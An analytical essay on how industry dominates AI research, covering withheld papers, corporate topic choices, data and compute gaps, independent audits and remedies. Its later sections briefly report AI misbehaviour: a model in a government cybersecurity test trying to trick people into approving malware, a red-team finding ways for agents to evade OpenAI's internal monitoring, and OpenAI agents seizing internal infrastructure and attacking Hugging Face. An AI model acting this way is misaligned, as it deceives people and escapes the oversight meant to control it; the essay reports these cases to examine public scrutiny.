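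The most detailed account of a policy change concerns Google DeepMind. In spring 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting of papers and more bureaucracy. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today. The chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai warned that the restrictions would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

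According to a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the changes tell researchers early on which work they can publish, so that they don't waste effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This doesn't really contradict the scientists, who complained about which papers DeepMind holds back. A laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that competitors most want to read. A six-month embargo would barely change the number of papers per year, though six months is a long head start in this field.

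Seven people from one laboratory are too few to show how much the whole industry withholds, but the impression that companies publish less is widespread. *Science* ran a report headlined "AI's top startups are barely publishing their research", as quoted by the blog Roughly Daily. The Information (2026) reported in June that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was responding to the frontier companies' retreat from publishing by urging academics to do openly published research instead of joining big technology companies.

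### Do companies influence what others study?

Companies could also shape the field through the work they do publish, if academics follow their choice of topics. Most of the evidence on this compares what companies and universities write about.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) is the largest such study. It compares about 680,000 peer-reviewed papers published between 2010 and 2022 by the 1,771 companies with at least one American AI patent with 5.3 million papers from 100 leading universities. A classifier, trained largely on papers from specialist conferences, identified the papers on responsible AI, meaning research on the ethical, social and legal side of the technology. A keyword search and a language model gave similar results.

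Of the 519 companies that had published AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI. The topic made up a smaller share of AI research at the 100 most productive companies than at the top 100 universities, although IBM, Google and Microsoft matched the elite universities. Companies' papers also dealt less often with moral and environmental questions, and their patents rarely cited responsible AI research.

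These results show a difference in interests, or at least in what companies are willing to publish, but not that companies changed what anyone else studied. The sample also misses a good deal of relevant work, because it covers only peer-reviewed papers up to 2022, while company research on AI safety often appears as reports on the company's website.

The same study also found that, of the 50 most-cited papers at three responsible AI conferences, 25 had an author at a company and six had only company authors. This points more towards influence, although the papers may have been highly cited only because they were good. Ten had an author at Google and nine had one at Microsoft. Between 10 and 19 of the 25 papers with industry authors therefore involved at least one of these two firms, which suggests concentration among firms as well as a high industry share.

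In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated their research on the stages before release, such as alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing, rather than on problems that arise once people use the product.

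This may be because developers have to do alignment and testing anyway. Companies may also avoid publishing papers on harm to users because those papers could become evidence in a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about why companies report less on their models' risks than on their abilities. We can't determine which explanation is right from the published papers, because a company may be studying such problems and keeping the results to itself.

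To show that companies influence research topics, researchers would need to compare topics before and after a change in exposure to companies, such as a university department gaining or losing corporate funding. A correlation between funding and topics isn't enough, because companies may well fund people who were already working on what interests them.

### Reasons for withholding, and some exceptions

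Competition is the most obvious reason for companies to withhold information. Compute, for example, is a competitive advantage that they may not want to discuss. Wan and colleagues think that the copyright lawsuits against several developers also discourage them from describing their training data.

The other main reason for withholding is misuse, since criminals can also use a published method or a downloadable model. This argument is hard to separate from self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to benefit if open ones face more scrutiny, though the warnings may still be true. Some critics go further and object to the research itself. One, in the *Science* report, argues that the research risks speeding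 up the development of dangerous models whether or not companies publish it.

A proof that OpenAI published in October 2026 complicates the picture of a general retreat from publication. It settles the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the work. OpenAI released one version for human readers and another in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can confirm the result without having to trust the company. But OpenAI did not release the models behind its proofs that month, so outsiders cannot repeat the search that produced them. A count of papers would show a major contribution to open science, even though OpenAI kept the more valuable system that can find such proofs.

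In the other case, the companies withheld the result itself. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published in December, said that they had restricted access to weaknesses their research had uncovered. The misuse argument is strong here because security researchers routinely keep a flaw quiet until the people responsible have had time to fix it. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses, and they say the public faces no immediate threat, a claim that academic cryptographers without access cannot check.

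## Private data, computing power and independent scrutiny

Outsiders who want to check a company's AI system need access to the model, the data behind it, or enough compute to build something similar. Companies have much better access to all three, but the evidence for this is much stronger for compute than for data.

### How products generate data

Suppose a programmer asks a company's AI assistant to fix some code, rejects the first answer, corrects one line of the second and keeps it. The company can record the request, both answers and the correction. These records show what people ask for and which answers they prefer, so the company can use them to adjust the next model. If that model is better, more people will use the product and the company will collect more records. A newcomer can't get these records, even if it buys the same chips and downloads the same public text.

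It is less clear how much this loop matters. Many business contracts forbid training on customers' requests, and a model probably improves very little from more requests like those it has already been trained on many times, such as requests for a polite email. OpenAI started with most of the users, yet its share of language-model services fell from 65% to 34% in three years, which suggests that the loop is not strong enough to decide the market.

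The *Science* study did not measure industry's share of data. Its WhatsApp example, repeated in Brookings' follow-up essay *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, is weak. The messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta can't read them in transit or train on them. The figure of 100 billion messages a day therefore doesn't show how much usable training data Meta has.

Testing directly how a company's user records affect its model would require training the same model with and without them, which only the company can do. Outsiders have much less detailed data. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a public tool for exploring how people use ChatGPT. Epoch AI built the tool on metadata from 8.3 million messages, which can reveal patterns of use but are not enough to train a chatbot.

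Companies also buy data. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to license its content to Amazon for training, and Meta was reportedly in similar talks with news organizations by the middle of that year, according to Stanford HAI. Companies also pay specialists to write and grade examples, but these datasets are less exclusive than user records. Transformer's weekly news digest *A secret AI framework won’t work* (August 2026) mentions reports that American start-ups supplying OpenAI and Anthropic also sell training datasets to Chinese companies. This kind of market favours companies over universities, which can't pay the prices, but it doesn't necessarily favour one company over another.

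The best counter-evidence is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Its developers removed duplicates, selected text for quality and used far less of it than the leading companies do. Stanford HAI considers it comparable to the much larger Grok 4 on benchmarks including AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students. But the index's own chart gives OLMo 3 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%, so OLMo got three times as many answers wrong. Careful curation makes up for a lot, but evidently not everything, and the remaining gap could come from Grok 4's size as easily as from its data.

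### The compute gap

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest history of the gap in computing power between industry and academia. It covers 650 notable models. Of those in the top quarter of their period for training compute, academic laboratories made about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team was a protein model trained on a US national laboratory's supercomputers. It used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest.

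Ordinary research showed a smaller gap. In papers from NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of academic teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams, so most industry teams used hardware that at least one academic team could match. Besiroglu and colleagues add that academic research is more varied and often doesn't need much compute, so part of the gap reflects different interests.

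The spending gap between industry and academia has since become enormous. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The main American plan for academics, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years, which is also about $433 million a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that six-year sum in about 24 days. The comparison is somewhat unfair because much of Anthropic's spending serves customers, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

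### Why outside estimates go wrong

Companies rarely publish the compute that went into a model, so most figures are estimates. Stanford HAI writes that outsiders can estimate training compute independently. The usual calculation is

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation,

where utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. When a developer doesn't report these numbers, Epoch AI may fill the gaps from public information or from typical training runs, and may infer the type of chip from the institution and the year. The errors multiply. Someone who guesses the number of chips, the running time and the utilisation each 50% too high gets an answer 3.4 times too high.

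If even these guesses are impossible, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method will overestimate the compute of any developer that gets unusually good results from its chips.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to the company, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders can estimate a model's compute without the company's help, as Stanford HAI says, but they can't tell how wrong their estimate is until the company tells them.

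A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may well have used more. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the statement. It makes Anthropic's engineers look good, but McCandlish draws a conclusion from it that would burden the company. Some laws and proposals apply only to models above 10²⁶ operations, and since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which he expects to bring more of its own models under regulation.

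The error concerns single training runs. It doesn't directly apply to estimates of the world's total AI compute, which Stanford HAI says come from revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports.

### From industry dominance to weaker scrutiny

Ahmed and colleagues worried most about what these gaps do to public oversight. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. To audit a leading AI model, researchers need access to it or to a comparable model.
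2. Academics increasingly have neither.
3. Nobody else carries out the same checks in the public interest.
4. Public-interest checks on leading models therefore become weaker.

Ahmed and colleagues don't state step 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

How much access an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to know. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-analysis products made more errors on women and on people with darker skin. They ran a set of photographs through the products, including Microsoft's, and compared the mistakes. They didn't need the companies' code, their training data or a large computer.

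Outsiders can still audit many models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were available through an API, so anyone who can pay can send them thousands of requests and publish the results. But such an audit shows what a model does without showing why, and an auditor who works under their own name may not see what an ordinary user sees. Researchers at Transluce found that leading models are less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user is a well-known figure in AI, according to Transformer.

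Outsiders also can't test a model that the company hasn't released. Anthropic's charts of December 2026 include three internal models, and the one from November scores clearly above its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The gap could widen, since Axios found staff at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. If the companies did that, outsiders could learn nothing about the most important systems by buying access.

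### Open-weight models as a reply

Academics who can't examine the internals of a closed model can download an open one of similar ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report puts the Chinese models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

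Such figures depend on the tests used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Raschka partly addresses this by using an index meant for comparisons over time. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag is probably longer.

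Even so, three months is a short delay for research on how advanced models work. Running the models is a bigger practical problem. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 3,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so a university needs at least 38 of them just to load it. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce that to 19. A hosting service can run the model for researchers, but those who want to examine its internal workings usually need control of the machines.

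A similar score also doesn't make one model a substitute for another. Finding that Kimi gives dangerous medical advice, for example, doesn't establish whether Claude does. Open-weight models are therefore useful for studying how such systems work in general, but poorly suited to auditing a particular closed product.

Open-weight models don't reduce industry's share. All the ones that Raschka names come from companies, including Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon. They can reduce concentration among firms, because they give users and researchers more suppliers to choose from. Academics depended on companies' releases well before the current models. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied Google's open language model BERT and its relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Companies have business reasons to keep releasing models, such as free testing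 and recruits who already know their tools, but they can stop when those reasons no longer hold.

### Governments and invited evaluators

Government bodies, as well as academics, can check models in the public interest. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test and reported that the model tried to trick real people into approving malware in open-source software. An academic with an ordinary account would have struggled to run that test. LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the German government's June 2026 decision to set up a similar body.

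But very few organizations have this kind of access. *Locked Down*, an essay on AI policy, names Anthropic, OpenAI and the British institute as the ones with models above a certain level of danger. In August 2026, the White House finalized a framework for voluntary testing before release but didn't publish it, so only participating companies had seen the rules. According to Transformer, the framework encourages companies to wait until a model is close to release before sharing it with the government. A company could use a model internally for months before anyone outside looked at it.

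Governments sometimes exercise power over AI companies. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 when the US government asked it to, and Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols before the Commerce Department lifted export controls on two of its models, according to the Economic Security Project. Neither case gave independent researchers more access.

Private evaluators need a developer's invitation to examine its internal systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* in October 2026. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training, when the test began.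 An outsider with a paid account could not have discovered this. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so the test seems to have helped. However, the developer can still decide how long evaluators stay, what they see and whether they return.

Invited evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. They dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking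 out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Outsiders can't determine who is right without the investigation's evidence. The dismissals didn't stop METR from publishing its critical report 13 days later. But the three researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to say will probably tell evaluators less.

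### Working inside or outside the companies

Safety research is also moving from universities to companies and better-funded non-profits, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. Bharat Chandar and Frazier worry about losing the experts who could govern AI, and have themselves stayed outside the companies. Expertise is collecting in what they call the "Silicon Tower", where staff use models months ahead of the public ones. They want to keep expertise outside the companies, but some of it is available only to people who work there.

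In the open letter *Bengio*, Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, urges employees who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He draws partly on his own experience, saying that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, made the opposite choice and joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He says he speaks only for himself, but he shared the post with both organizations' communications staff before publishing it.

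Industry money can also compromise outside researchers. The MIT project behind the Brookings essay has received grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture. Its warnings about industry could still be right, and if anything they run against its funders' interests, but the grants show how hard it is to find researchers with no ties to industry.

### What the remedies would supply

Ahmed and colleagues wanted enough capacity outside industry to audit companies' models or build alternatives in the public interest, rather than a fixed share of AI research for academia. It makes sense to judge each remedy by whether it would help with auditing or with building alternatives.

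Public compute such as NAIRR would let academics run large open-weight models and train small ones. The National Science Foundation opened a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, partly with resources that companies donated. Besiroglu and colleagues would prioritize work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But even a university with a thousand chips couldn't inspect a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

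Publicly funded models would be the alternative. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) objects that governments can't afford the staff, and that the "mission-driven" experts who would work for less don't exist. The objection is serious given what companies pay leading researchers, although the Allen Institute's OLMo shows that a non-profit can build a respectable model.

The final training run may be less of an obstacle than people assume. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% utilisation,

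10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million, a third of NAIRR's proposed yearly budget. If McCandlish is right, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less compute than this. But the estimate excludes the cost of staff, data and failed experiments, and a public project without Anthropic's unpublished methods would produce a weaker model for the same money.

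A legal right of access would help auditors more directly. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to certain data from very large online platforms. A comparable right for AI could cover usage records, older versions of a model or supervised tests of unreleased models. It would have to protect users' privacy and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. For these reasons, Besiroglu and colleagues prefer structured access, where researchers study a system under controlled conditions.

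Protecting good-faith testing would be much cheaper. A company can close the account of someone who probes its model for dangerous behaviour, or threaten to sue them. A rule against this would make audits like Buolamwini and Gebru's safer to carry out, but it wouldn't give outsiders any information about internal models.

To measure companies' private data and computing power, outsiders need companies to disclose more, and they need a way to check what is disclosed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Its sample report includes an entry for the part of customer use that the company trains on, which would give outsiders a first measure of the data feedback loop.

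The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls for mandatory reporting of serious incidents and powers to investigate them. OpenAI's conduct supports the case. In August 2026 the company revealed that its agents had taken over part of its internal infrastructure several weeks before they attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and that it had kept training and evaluating the models. Outsiders had no way of knowing about either until then.
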